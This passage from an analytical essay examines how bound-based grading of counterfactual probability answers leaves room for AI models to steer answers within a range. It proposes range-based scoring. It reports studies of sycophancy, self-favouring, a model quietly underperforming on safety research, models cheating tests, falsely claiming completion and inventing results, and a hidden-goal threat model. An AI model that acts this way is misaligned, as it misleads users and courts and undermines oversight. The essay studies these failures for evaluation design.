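Tolerance weakens the grader's check far more when the bounds are tight but sensitive to sampling error. In the lawsuit over Mr A's death, the only acceptable answer for PN was 1. If the trial had only 1,000 untreated patients, however, the tolerance would have to be so large that every answer from 0 to 1 would pass.

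### What hidden error does to decisions

The civil court's threshold of one half lies a quarter of the way up the range for the headache trial, so a patient loses with an answer of 0.4 and wins with an answer of 0.8. The range is the same for all 600 treated patients with headaches. If they all sue, the court decides all 600 cases on the same number, although the trial shows only that the drug caused between 200 and 600 of the headaches.

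Replacing the threshold with a sliding scale would reduce the effect but not remove it. A court that paid each claimant in proportion to PN would pay twice as much for an answer of 0.8 as for one of 0.4.

A larger error does not necessarily do more harm. If the range ran from 0.6 to 0.9, the claimant would win on every acceptable answer, so an error of 0.3 would not change the verdict. If the range ran from 0.49 to 0.52, an error of 0.02 could reverse the verdict. A grader concerned about a particular decision can at least check whether the range crosses the threshold.

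Over many questions, the pattern of the errors matters more than their size. Suppose a model answers 400 questions, each with a range 0.4 wide, and its errors are independent, average zero, and have a standard deviation of 0.115, the same as a number picked uniformly at random from a range of that width. Errors in opposite directions mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum is only 0.115 × √400, or 2.3.

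Now suppose that every answer is 0.04 lower than the model would otherwise have given, a tenth of the range. These shifts don't cancel, so they add up to 400 × 0.04, or 16. If each answer sets the share of a £1 million claim that a manufacturer must pay, the independent errors typically change the total bill by about £2.3 million either way, while the steady shift cuts it by £16 million. By the ninth question, the total shift is already larger than the typical total of the independent errors. A bound-based grader gives full credit to all 400 answers in either case, as long as each stays inside its range.

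The standard deviation of 2.3 is probably too low, because one model's errors are unlikely to be independent. If each pair of errors had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the sum would be about 14.7, nearly as large as the effect of the shift. A model with a habit, such as always assuming that drugs rarely protect anyone, can therefore distort the sum about as much as one that leans towards a party.

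The shift of 0.04 might bring the answers closer to the truth if the true values lie low in their ranges, but the grader cannot tell whether they do. The total of 16 therefore measures how far the model has moved the outcome, not the accuracy of its answers. A model is steering when it chooses values inside the bounds because they serve some interest, whether or not it intends to. Training can produce steering without anyone planning it.

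### Whether there is anything to be wrong about

We can speak of hidden error only if PN has a true value. The statistician Philip Dawid, whose later work with Musio and Murtas supplied the example of Ann's aspirin, has long been suspicious of that idea. Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, objects that nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes or check assumptions about them, even though a researcher's conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He also proposes what he calls Jeffreys's law, which says that two models should lead to the same inferences if no observation can distinguish them.

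Populations A and B are two such models, so by Jeffreys's law nobody should infer a PN of 0.4 from one and 0.9 from the other. On this view, the proof at the start of this section reveals no hidden error, because there was never a fact that could make the answer wrong. This view is easiest to accept when outcomes depend partly on chance. If something like a coin toss in the patient's body decided whether she got a headache that day, it is unclear what would determine how a different toss would have landed on a day without the drug.

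Judea Pearl, Tian's co-author on the bounds, replied in the same journal with *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2000), which calls Dawid's warning either empty or self-contradictory. Pearl argues that untestable assumptions do no harm if the conclusions about counterfactuals have no practical consequences, and that any practical consequences would provide a test. He reads the claim that aspirin cured someone's headache as a prediction that aspirin will help the same person next time, which researchers could check by following people through many headaches.

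The first half of this dilemma is sound, but the second is too hasty, because a decision can matter a great deal without ever producing the feedback that would correct it. A verdict has large consequences for both sides, but nothing that happens afterwards shows whether the drug caused that headache.

Repeated observations of headaches, as in Pearl's example, would help. If some people always got a headache with the drug and never without it, a long enough record would reveal them, provided that people do not change over time. But this is a different kind of data, and it cannot be collected for an event that happens only once, such as Mr A's death. Even for headaches, it may not determine PN. If every patient had a 60% risk on each day with the drug and a 40% risk on each day without it, the record would confirm those risks, but PN for any one day could still be anywhere between 1/3 and 1.

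The two men disagree less about the trial itself than their language suggests. Pearl accepts a version of Jeffreys's law that applies to future observations, and he holds that a single ordinary trial does not determine PN without further assumptions. Neither position gives a grader who has only the trial's records a way to tell a PN of 0.4 from one of 0.9.

Robins and Greenland (2000), in a *Comment* printed after Pearl's, defend counterfactuals as useful. They argue that Dawid concentrated on randomised trials in which everyone follows instructions, and that studies without randomisation, or in which patients ignore their assignment, need counterfactuals or something logically equivalent. This is a good reason to keep using counterfactuals, but it doesn't settle whether there is a fact about the outcome a patient would have had under the treatment they didn't receive.

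Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, proposes a compromise between Pearl and Dawid. Pearl's method makes every model that involves chance deterministic by adding hidden variables that fix how each person would respond. Beckers shows that these variables may correspond to nothing real, even in simple cases. This supports Dawid, but Beckers rejects Dawid's further conclusion that counterfactuals are meaningless in such cases. He argues that if a model includes every real cause of the outcome and leaves the rest to chance, a person's potential outcomes must be independent of each other, and counterfactual questions then have definite probabilities as answers.

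In the headache trial, if the drug were the only cause and everything else were chance, PN on this account would be 0.6. But suppose half the patients carry a gene that gives them a headache rate of 90% with the drug and 10% without it, and the rates for the other half are 30% and 70%. The trial's totals would be the same, but PN would be 0.75. The answer depends on the full list of causes, which the grader cannot learn from the trial, leaving only the range. Beckers acknowledges that such lists are hard to obtain in practice. He thinks the prospects are best for systems people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes.

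Dawid's later position is milder than the view that error is empty, and it allows counterfactuals for questions about the causes of an effect. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021), Dawid and Musio argue only that the answers to these questions are partly arbitrary. Knowing more about the structure of the problem can reduce the arbitrariness but in general cannot remove it. In an interview with Vovk and Shafer, *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid still complains of "too many ambiguities" in such questions.

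Even if the strictest reading is correct and an answer of 0.4 is no more false than one of 0.9, the patient who sues still loses at 0.4 and wins at 0.9. Over 400 claims, a shift of 0.04 still moves £16 million from one side to the other. That sum compares the model's answers with those it would otherwise have given, so it doesn't depend on a true value. If anything, that reading makes steering harder to excuse, because nobody could then defend a convenient number as the best estimate of a fact.

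## How a model comes to favour one end of the range

A shift of a tenth of the range, repeated over 400 claims, moved £16 million without lowering the model's score. The grader's score cannot cause this shift, because every answer inside the bounds earns the same score. But it doesn't prevent the shift either, so weak influences from elsewhere in training can determine where in the range the answers fall.

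### What a flat reward leaves unchanged

R(v) is the score that bound-based grading gives to an answer v for PN in the headache trial. The score is 1 if v is inside the bounds and 0 if it is outside them.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, training samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If the answers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, training makes 0.2 less likely and reinforces 0.4 and 0.9 equally. If they are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, all three scores equal the average, so the model does not change.

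Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the model they started with. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result of such training, where β is the strength of the penalty:

new probability of v ∝ old probability of v × exp(R(v)/β)

All answers inside the bounds have the same R, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and their relative odds don't change. Suppose that before training, a model answers below 1/3 in 10% of cases, between 1/3 and 1/2 in 60%, and above 1/2 in 30%. With a weak penalty, training nearly eliminates the answers below 1/3, and the other two shares rise to about 67% and 33%. The model's score rises from 90% to almost 100%, but the model is still twice as likely to give an answer that would lose the patient's case as one that would win it.

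Without the penalty, the outcome is less predictable. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that any distribution over correct answers is then equally good, including one that gives the same answer every time. Training tends to end near that extreme. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training from eight random starting models produced almost entirely valid outputs with almost no variety every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this collapse to the objective itself, which the penalty only counteracts. The headache example suggests why this happens. An answer that comes up twice as often is reinforced twice as often, so a small early lead grows, and a mild habit in the original model can become fixed even though nobody rewarded it.

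### What a small approval term adds

Developers also train models on people's judgements of their answers. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, cite work by Sharma and colleagues from 2024, which found that assistants trained on human feedback shift their answers to match a user's stated belief. Sharma and colleagues traced part of this to preference data that reward agreement over correctness. So the full reward may look more like this, where a(v) is the user's approval of the answer and ε is its weight:

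R(v) = (1 if v is inside the bounds, 0 otherwise) + ε × a(v)

Suppose the user is the drug manufacturer's lawyer, who prefers low values of PN, so that a(v) = 1 − v. Every answer inside the bounds earns the same 1 from the grader, so the best answer for the model is the one with the most approval, which is 1/3. An answer below 1/3 would lose that 1 and gain at most ε/3 in approval, so it would give a higher total only if ε exceeded 3. If the user is the patient's lawyer and a(v) = v, the best answer is 1. For every ε between 0 and 3, the best answer is the end of the range that the user prefers, and the grader gives it full credit in both cases.

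How close training brings the model to that end depends on the penalty. By the formula above, approval from the patient's lawyer multiplies the odds of answering 1 instead of 1/3 by exp(2ε/3β). In the table below, ε = 0.01 and the model starts out equally likely to give any value in the range.

| Penalty β | Odds of answering 1 instead of 1/3 | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 to 1 | 0.67 |
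| 0.01 | 1.9 to 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 786 to 1 | 0.90 |

An approval term worth a hundredth of the main reward has almost no effect on the model's answer when the penalty is strong, but almost entirely determines it when the penalty is weak. Approval may also peak before the end of the range. A lawyer may find a PN of exactly 1 hard to believe, and her approval would then be highest for the most favourable number she still finds credible.

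Uncertainty about the grader moves the best answer inwards too. A model with the trial's counts can compute the bounds as well as the grader can, but it may not know how much tolerance the grader allows for sampling error. Say its uncertainty about the lowest acceptable answer follows a normal curve centred on 1/3 with standard deviation s. For the manufacturer's lawyer, the expected reward is:

Φ((v − 1/3)/s) + ε(1 − v)

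Moving up from 1/3 makes a pass more likely but costs approval. The two effects balance at a distance of z standard deviations above 1/3, where:

z = √(2 ln(1/(ε s √(2π))))

With s = 0.03 and ε = 0.1, the best answer is 0.43. Cutting ε to 0.01 raises it only to 0.45, because z grows very slowly as ε shrinks. If the model can estimate the limit ten times more precisely, with s = 0.003 and ε = 0.01, the best answer falls to 0.35. All three answers are below one half, so the manufacturer wins with any of them. The patient's lawyer gets no such adjustment, because the upper limit of 1 is certain.

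### Four sources and what each predicts

Besides a user's approval, a habit picked up from training text may cause a one-sided answer. Much of the writing on causation assumes monotonicity, which puts PN at the bottom of its range. A model that has absorbed this assumption will answer 1/3 for the headache trial no matter who asks, so the bias is constant. A low PN still helps some parties, such as a manufacturer accused of causing harm.

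The other three sources produce interest-dependent bias. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, favours whoever is asking, so the answer should move when the other side's lawyer asks, and return to its usual place when the question gives no hint of a side. Self-favouring benefits the model or its developer. It should appear when the answer bears on the model's own work or its developer's products, regardless of who asks. A hidden goal favours some outcome in the world, such as a drug staying on sale. A model with such a goal might act on it only when the stakes are high, and answer a classroom exercise with the same numbers neutrally.

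The table shows where each source would push the answer, using the habit and the goal just described.

| Source | Patient's lawyer asks whether the drug caused a headache | Manufacturer's lawyer asks the same | Neutral user asks whether the drug caused a recovery | Neutral user asks whether the developer's own product caused an injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit from training text | low | low | low | low |
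| Sycophancy | high | low | no push | no push |
| Self-favouring | no push | no push | no push | low |
| Hidden goal (keeping the drug on sale) | low | low | high | no push |

A model with the habit gives the two lawyers the same answers as a model with the hidden goal. Their answers differ on the recovery, where a high PN is good for the drug, and on the developer's own product, which has no bearing on whether the drug stays on sale. Several sources can also affect a model at once. A model with both the habit and some sycophancy might give the patient's lawyer a number that looks balanced because it is near the middle, when the two influences just happen to cancel.

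### Measurements of sycophancy

Nobody appears to have measured steering inside counterfactual bounds. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers held the data fixed and changed the request.

In the closest of these, Balani and Panda gave a language model a summary of a study's results with one of four instructions. The neutral instruction was to give a balanced description, and the others were to be completely honest, to look only for weaknesses, and to search for any sign of a meaningful effect. The summary also came in four versions: a real effect, an apparent effect explained by a third factor, a large study that found nothing, and a small, inconclusive study. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. A second model, given the correct interpretation, judged whether each of the 480 reports got the substance wrong or only slanted the tone.

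| Share of reports with the substance wrong | Neutral | Honest | Look for weaknesses | Look for an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Effect explained by a third factor | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Large study, no effect | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Small, inconclusive study | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

The model invented no numbers. When told to find weaknesses in a real effect, it cited the sample size or the suspicious uniformity of the results as reasons for doubt. Steering inside a range would be similar, since every number is defensible and the model would choose among them to suit the request. The inconclusive study, which left the most room for interpretation, was the only one the model misreported under all four instructions.

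The 100% figure is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it looks. In most of those reports, the model did not claim the effect the user wanted but concluded that there was definitely no effect. The data could not support that either, so the model was overconfident in the opposite direction from the request. The instructions were also far blunter than a lawyer's would need to be, since they told the model which direction of effect to look for.

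Balani and Panda also describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues (2026) that used subtler pressure. Two coding agents (models that write and run their own analysis code) reanalysed four published political science datasets that showed little or no effect. The agents refused when asked outright for significant results, and called the request scientific misconduct. But they complied when the researchers described searching through alternative analyses as a way of reporting uncertainty, and they produced inflated estimates. The inflation was larger where the original study's design left more choices open. The experiment did not involve ranges of counterfactual answers, but if the pattern carries over, sycophancy should move answers further in wide ranges than in narrow ones.

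*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two widely used agents, Claude Code and Codex, on checking published results. One version of the prompt told them to explore defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to those in the original paper. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias*, this prompt raised Codex's accuracy on reproducible results from 62.1% to 74.1% but cut its detection of irreproducible ones from 90% to 60%. In some cases where the analysis could not be completed, both agents correctly said so under the ordinary prompt but made up plausible results under the new one, filling the gaps with figures from the original paper.

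Vaughan reports that in a companion study, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), a prompt favouring the hypothesis raised the share of agents' supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%. The statistical analysis stayed the same, but the agents selected different results to report, so a grader who checked only the calculations would have found nothing wrong.

These percentages cannot be combined into a general rate of sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers use the word for behaviour as different as accepting a false claim, praising the user too much and withholding criticism. The rate also varies by subject in ordinary use. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25%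 of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). A model can seldom be shown to be wrong on those two subjects, and the same is true of counterfactual answers inside their bounds, though these results do not cover numerical questions.

### Measurements of self-preference and of behaviour that follows an outcome

The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its daily work (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). People graded the results by the standard they apply to employees. None met that standard, not even the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

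This preference would matter if a developer used a model as the grader. Two answers inside the bounds have equal scores, and a model that had to choose between them might favour the one that resembled its own. But the models in Hong's finding may favour work because it is theirs, or they may not recognise what makes the human version better, in which case the same flaw made their work worse and led them to overrate it. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by swapping the names on the work. A model that favours itself should choose the text labelled as its own, while one with poor judgement should go on choosing the same text.

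Favouring one's developer is closer to what would matter in a lawsuit. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes experiments on two coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex, and reports that they give priority to their own company's models. The authors repeated the experiments with newer models. The reported preference fits self-favouring, but habit could also produce it if an agent's training included more examples of its developer's products than of anyone else's. Neither experiment asked for a number within a range, so it remains a guess that a model that prefers its developer's products would also shift a probability in its developer's favour.

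There is less evidence that an outcome can influence a model's work. The best comes from OpenAI, which reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without disclosing it (covered in Zvi's *AI #194*). On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as research to make models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no such gap. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work and that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, but it did not find the exact cause. Its monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour. The finding shows that a task's purpose can affect a model's performance without the model saying so, though it does not prove a hidden goal of the kind in the table. A model that can hold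 back effort in this way could also choose its numbers in the same way.

### Systematic error without scheming

Large and consistent errors don't require a hidden goal, though that is the most alarming of the four sources. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make this argument about AI agents that do safety research. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps judge whether the next is safe. They argue that this plan could produce convincing but badly wrong assessments even if the agents aren't scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

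Bowkis and colleagues start with tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future model. People train agents on such tasks by rewarding work that looks right to them, which removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. An agent's mistakes may also look unlike human ones, which makes them harder to spot, and agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. Ten papers that all rest on one false assumption may look like ten independent pieces of evidence. In most fields later results expose such errors, but the researchers fear that an AI company could release a dangerous model before that happens.

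Bowkis and colleagues point to failures that are already common when tasks become very hard. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures support the claim that models present unfinished work as finished. They are weaker evidence that such errors will escape review, because the developers caught these failures in their own tests, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

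With bound-based grading, that second claim doesn't depend on a forecast. Suppose a model gets 100 answers wrong, 40 of them outside the bounds and 60 inside. Training on the grader's score can remove the 40 but has no effect on the 60. The model then becomes more accurate, but the grader cannot detect any of its remaining errors. Other fields can rely on later outcomes to correct such errors, but a counterfactual outcome is never observed.

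The argument explains less about why errors would lean in one direction. Reviewers' blind spots can reward errors that please them, but a flat reward inside the bounds is the same at both ends, so the 60 remaining errors could be evenly spread. They lean one way only if something else pushes them, and shared training is enough to do that. If many copies of one model habitually assume that drugs protect nobody, their answers will lean the same way, and agreement among the copies will be no evidence that they are right.

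### The case for honest error

Much of the one-sidedness in models' work may therefore be honest error, meaning error that does not depend on who gains from it. Several findings support this. Under Balani and Panda's neutral instruction, the model got the substance wrong in only 1 of 120 reports. Their 100% result went against the user's wishes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of Epoch's tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Nothing suggests that anyone gained from this error, but it would have misled readers as badly as a deliberate distortion.

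A larger study supports the same conclusion. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports on 936 AI agents that spent 12 weeks choosing, running and publishing their own studies. The agents acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones, and they commonly retracted mistaken claims in public before publication. They also frequently overstated null findings and overlooked errors in their code. Agents that were distorting results to look successful would be unlikely to overstate null findings.

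However, most of these agents were not told which answer anyone preferred. Experiments that introduced a preferred answer found large shifts, sometimes in the same kind of agent that behaved well without one. Honest error is the better first explanation when a question gives no hint of what the user wants. Once a lawyer has said which side she is on, the evidence for sycophancy is strong enough that a court should not assume the model is free of it. A court should be equally suspicious when a question affects the model's developer, although the evidence for that bias is weaker.

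One-sided answers alone cannot show which explanation is right. A model that always assumes monotonicity will give the low end on every question, and if the same manufacturers are always the ones being sued, it will seem to favour them. Experimenters can distinguish the explanations by asking the same question with a different beneficiary and checking whether the model still favours the same end of the range.

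Another test keeps the beneficiary fixed and varies the data. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes a method called selective replay, which runs an agent repeatedly on random subsamples of a dataset to estimate how much more likely the agent is to choose an analysis when the result looks favourable. According to the paper, agents show some caution of their own about searching for good-looking results, but this caution gives no statistical guarantee.

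The same idea could work for the headache trial. Suppose a model answers 0.6 for the patient's lawyer and explains that it treated each person's two potential outcomes as independent. Under that assumption, PN equals the share of untreated patients without a headache. In a random subsample of 20 untreated patients, that share will be one half or less about a quarter of the time, and the patient would then lose. If the model's explanation is sincere, it will keep the assumption and report the lower value. If it is steering towards a win, it will tend to drop independence in just those subsamples and give a reason for a higher value. The test would miss a model that always used the most favourable assumption, since it would never need to switch, and one that steered only when it classified the case as real.

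## Asking for the whole range instead of one number

A model that must give one number for PN has to pick a point between 1/3 and 1, and nothing in the trial can show that it picked badly. The grader can instead ask for the lowest and highest values of PN that fit the trial. The only correct answer is 1/3 and 1.

The two ends of the range depend only on the headache rates, so populations A and B share the range from 1/3 to 1, although PN was 0.4 in one and 0.9 in the other. If two populations have different ranges, their headache rates must differ, and a large enough trial will reveal the difference. The proof that a false point can pass every test therefore doesn't apply to a false range. An answer of "0.4 to 0.9" is wrong at both ends, even if the true PN is 0.7.

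Sampling error also causes less trouble. If the grader asks for the range implied by the observed rates, the model and the grader use the same counts, so their answers should agree up to rounding. Those rates may still differ from the population's, which the wider intervals of Imbens and Manski address separately.

Researchers often change a question to one that data can answer. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) gives an example from studies in which an outside influence, such as a random offer, nudges people towards a treatment. The data don't determine the treatment's average effect on everyone, so researchers often report its average effect on the people whose choice the nudge changed. A range tells the headache patient less than she hoped, but it addresses her own question, which seems better than answering a different one.

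### Proving a range with arithmetic

The grader can recompute the bounds with software or ask the model to prove them. A proof that the bounds are sharp has to show that some mix of patients reaches each end and that no mix goes beyond it.

For the first part, the model lists the four shares in each of the two extreme mixes, one where the drug harms 20% of patients and one where it harms 60%. The grader checks that no share is negative, that each mix adds up to 100%, and that each mix gives headache rates of 60% and 40%. It then divides the harmed share in each mix by 0.6 and gets 1/3 and 1.

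The second part is a short inequality. For the low end, subtracting the untreated headache rate from the treated one gives harmed − protected = 0.2. The protected share cannot be negative, so the harmed share is at least 0.2 and PN is at least 1/3. For the high end, harmed + affected either way = 0.6. The share affected either way cannot be negative, so the harmed share is at most 0.6 and PN is at most 1.

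Both inequalities are solutions of the linear programme's dual. A dual solution is a list of multipliers, one for each equation. The low end uses 1 for the treated rate and −1 for the untreated rate, and the high end uses 1 for the treated rate alone. Adding up the multiplied equations gives each response type a coefficient:

| | Harmed | Protected | Affected either way | Affected neither way | Total |
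|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share to be bounded | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | unknown |
| Low end | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| High end | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

No coefficient in the top row is smaller than the matching one in the low-end row or larger than the matching one in the high-end row, so the unknown total is at least 0.2 and at most 0.6. The grader doesn't need to know how the model found the multipliers.

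If a range is false, at least one part of its proof fails. Suppose a model's answer gives 1/2 as the lowest possible PN. The proof would need multipliers showing that at least 30% of patients are harmed, but none exist, because a mix with 20% harmed fits the trial. If the answer gives 0.2 instead, the proof would need a mix with 12% harmed, but the two headache rates would then make the protected share −8%, which is impossible. A theorem of linear programming guarantees that both parts of the proof exist for the correct ends of the range.

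The proofs stay manageable in larger problems. With ten treatments and ten outcomes, the linear programme has 100 billion unknowns but at most 190 independent equations (100 from the outside records and 90 from the trial). Some mix that reaches an end of the range therefore has at most 190 shares above zero, and the model needs at most 190 multipliers. The grader can find the extreme coefficients one treatment at a time, because each coefficient is a sum of one number per treatment.

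A proposed range is harder to check when the causal diagram has several independent hidden factors. A model can still present a population that reaches the end it proposes, but polynomial programmes generally have no comparably short proof that no compatible population goes beyond it. The sampling method of Zhang and colleagues has the same gap, because it finds compatible causal models without showing that it has found the most extreme ones.

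### Scoring a range

Let L and U be the computed bounds and l and u the ends that the model reports. A simple score subtracts the two distances:

score = 1 − |l − L| − |u − U|

In the headache trial, "0.4 to 0.9" scores about 0.83, and only "1/3 to 1" scores 1.

This score penalizes steering. Under bound-based grading, the smallest approval bonus could pull an answer to one end of the range, because moving inside the range carried no penalty. Suppose the manufacturer's lawyer prefers a low upper end, which adds ε(1 − u) to the reward. Lowering u by 0.1 now adds a penalty of 0.1 and a bonus of 0.1ε, so it raises the reward only if ε is greater than 1. Squared distances would protect less well, since very small shifts would carry almost no penalty. The model would then get the highest reward by setting u to 1 − ε/2, or 0.995 when ε is 0.01, so its upper end would always be slightly too low.

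The grader could also penalize errors that make the range too narrow more than errors that make it too wide. A range that is too narrow rules out values the data allow, while one that is too wide is true but less informative than it could be. If the penalty for narrowing errors is three times as large, a model with the correct bounds still does best by reporting them exactly. A model that is uncertain about the lower bound does best by setting its lower end where it assigns a 25% probability to the real bound being lower.

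Interval forecasts usually get a different kind of score. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) uses the Winkler score, which penalizes a forecaster for the width of the interval and adds a second penalty if the truth falls outside it. For a 95% interval, the second penalty is 40 times the distance by which the interval misses. The grader of the headache question can't compute the second penalty, because nobody knows the true PN. If the grader penalizes only width, any single number gets the best score, whether or not it is true. If the grader rewards only ranges that contain the computed bounds, "0 to 1" gets the best score on every question.

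Even a grader who knew the true PN should not use the Winkler score to ask for an identified set, because that score rewards forecasters for reporting where they think the true value is. The analyst who doubted that the drug protects many people would expect the best score from reporting the interval from 0.34 to 0.73, although the trial allows every value up to 1.

### An impossibility result and why it does not apply

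In 2012, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed that no continuous scoring rule whose score is a single number can always give forecasters a strict incentive to report their lower and upper probabilities honestly. This seems to rule out scoring ranges at all. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves a general version of the theorem.

Two weather forecasters illustrate why. One believes the chance of rain is exactly 60%, and the other believes only that it is between 0% and 100%. Each gets a score once it has rained or stayed dry. For honesty to be the second forecaster's best policy, reporting "0% to 100%" must have an expected score at least as high as reporting "60%", whatever the real chance of rain is, including 60%. The first forecaster, who is sure of 60%, then loses nothing by reporting "0% to 100%", so the rule doesn't strictly reward her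 honesty. Singh and colleagues show that a rule under which honesty is never a disadvantage must give every forecast the same score.

They attribute the problem to indecision. A forecaster who believes in a range of probabilities has no single expected score to maximise, since one report may be better if the chance of rain is 50% and another if it is 70%. In their solution, the person using the forecast makes a decision based on the reported range and pays the forecaster a share of what the decision earns. If the user announced in advance how she would weigh the probabilities in the range, the forecaster could report one well-chosen probability that leads to the same decision as the full range. She therefore announces only the odds of each possible weighting and draws one at random after receiving the report, which makes honest reporting strictly best.

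The theorem covers private beliefs that a grader scores against a later event. It doesn't apply to the headache trial, because the grader can compute the range from the counts before the model answers, and the score compares the two numbers the model reports with the two it computed. The random payment wouldn't work here anyway, since no later event reveals what would have happened without the drug.

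The difficulty returns if the grader asks what share of patients the drug might plausibly protect, because that question goes beyond the data. The model's range then reflects its own judgement, and the grader can't score it against anything in the trial.

### How well language models give ranges

Most existing tests ask models for intervals around facts the testers know, and the models do poorly. Epstein and colleagues used estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. On average, the 99% intervals of several small models contained the right answer only 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals contained it almost as often as its 99% intervals did (63% versus 64%). *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that 95% intervals contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. More effort produced wider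 intervals but did not significantly improve that rate.

In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave twelve models invented datasets with a story about the causes at work, and asked for causal effects and intervals. Every model did worst on intervals, and three quarters of the incorrect intervals were centred on the truth but too narrow. The data could not determine an answer to some questions, so the correct response was to decline. Models that answered nearly all the other questions correctly declined only about half of these. The most common reasoning error was to claim that the data determine an effect when they don't.

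In the headache trial, this error would mean giving a single number instead of a range. The best model on this part of the test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 96% of the right-or-wrong tasks in the more realistic of two exams, so the error is avoidable. But declining to answer would also serve the headache patient poorly, because the patient wouldn't learn that PN is at least 1/3.

None of these tests asked a language model for an identified set. Computing one should be easier than guessing an unknown fact, since a model with the trial's counts and a standard solver doesn't have to judge what the answer is. Judging by these results, the most likely mistake is to treat the identified set as a confidence interval and make it too narrow.

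Other researchers train specialised neural networks for the task. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes one called IV-ICL, which returns bounds on a treatment's effect in studies that rely on an outside nudge. The survey reports that these bounds are more reliable than those of traditional methods and much faster to compute. However, they come from quantiles of a predicted distribution, so they depend on the prior used in training. Moon and Schorfheide proved that a Bayesian interval can leave out part of the identified set however large the sample. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) describes a network trained on a prior that excludes no causal model with finitely many values, so it at least does not rule out compatible answers from the start. Where the problem is a linear programme, a grader could check either network's bounds with the two-part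 proof.

### Where the freedom goes

A model that favours one side can no longer move the ends of a given range, but it may still be able to choose which range to compute, most simply by adding an assumption. Assuming monotonicity, for example, narrows the range [1/3, 1] to the single value 1/3. If the report gives this value without stating the assumption, it looks like a precise finding and the manufacturer wins the case.

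A model could do this without any intention to mislead. Tian and Pearl note that epidemiologists commonly use the same figure, the excess risk ratio, as the probability of causation. The two are equal only if there is no confounding and the exposure never prevents the outcome, and Tian and Pearl say these assumptions are "rarely made explicit". A model trained on this literature could easily learn to leave them out. A different assumption can favor the patient. If the drug protects at least 15% of patients, PN is between 0.58 and 1, and the patient wins.

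The choice of data gives similar freedom. Suppose researchers had also tested every patient for the gene in the earlier example. Carriers, who make up half of the patients, had headache rates of 90% with the drug and 10% without it, while the other half had rates of 30% and 70%. The drug therefore harms between 80% and 90% of carriers and between 0% and 30% of the others. Averaging the two halves gives 40% to 60% of all patients, so PN for a patient whose gene status is unknown lies between 2/3 and 1. A model that ignores the gene will report 1/3 to 1. That range is correct for the data it used, but it leaves the case undecided when the full data would decide it for the patient.

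Leaving out data is easier to catch than adding an assumption. In the linear programmes of Xie and Li, each source of data is an optional constraint, and adding one can narrow the range but never widen it. A grader who runs the programme with all the available data will therefore see whether the model's range is too wide.

Wording is harder to score. "The drug may have caused as few as one in three of these headaches" and "the drug may have caused every one of these headaches" both describe the range from 1/3 to 1. A model can slant a correct calculation this way, as the coding agents showed when they kept the same statistical analysis but chose different results to report. A grader can require a fixed sentence that gives both ends, but a lawyer may still quote only half of it.

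### One range for each set of assumptions

In a training exercise, the grader can specify the assumptions along with the question. Real users seldom do, and a model that chooses the assumptions for them regains much of its freedom to choose the answer. The model can instead list several sets of assumptions and give the range for each. In the headache trial, PN equals (0.2 + protected share)/0.6, which gives the following list.

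| Assumption, in addition to random assignment | PN |
|---|---|
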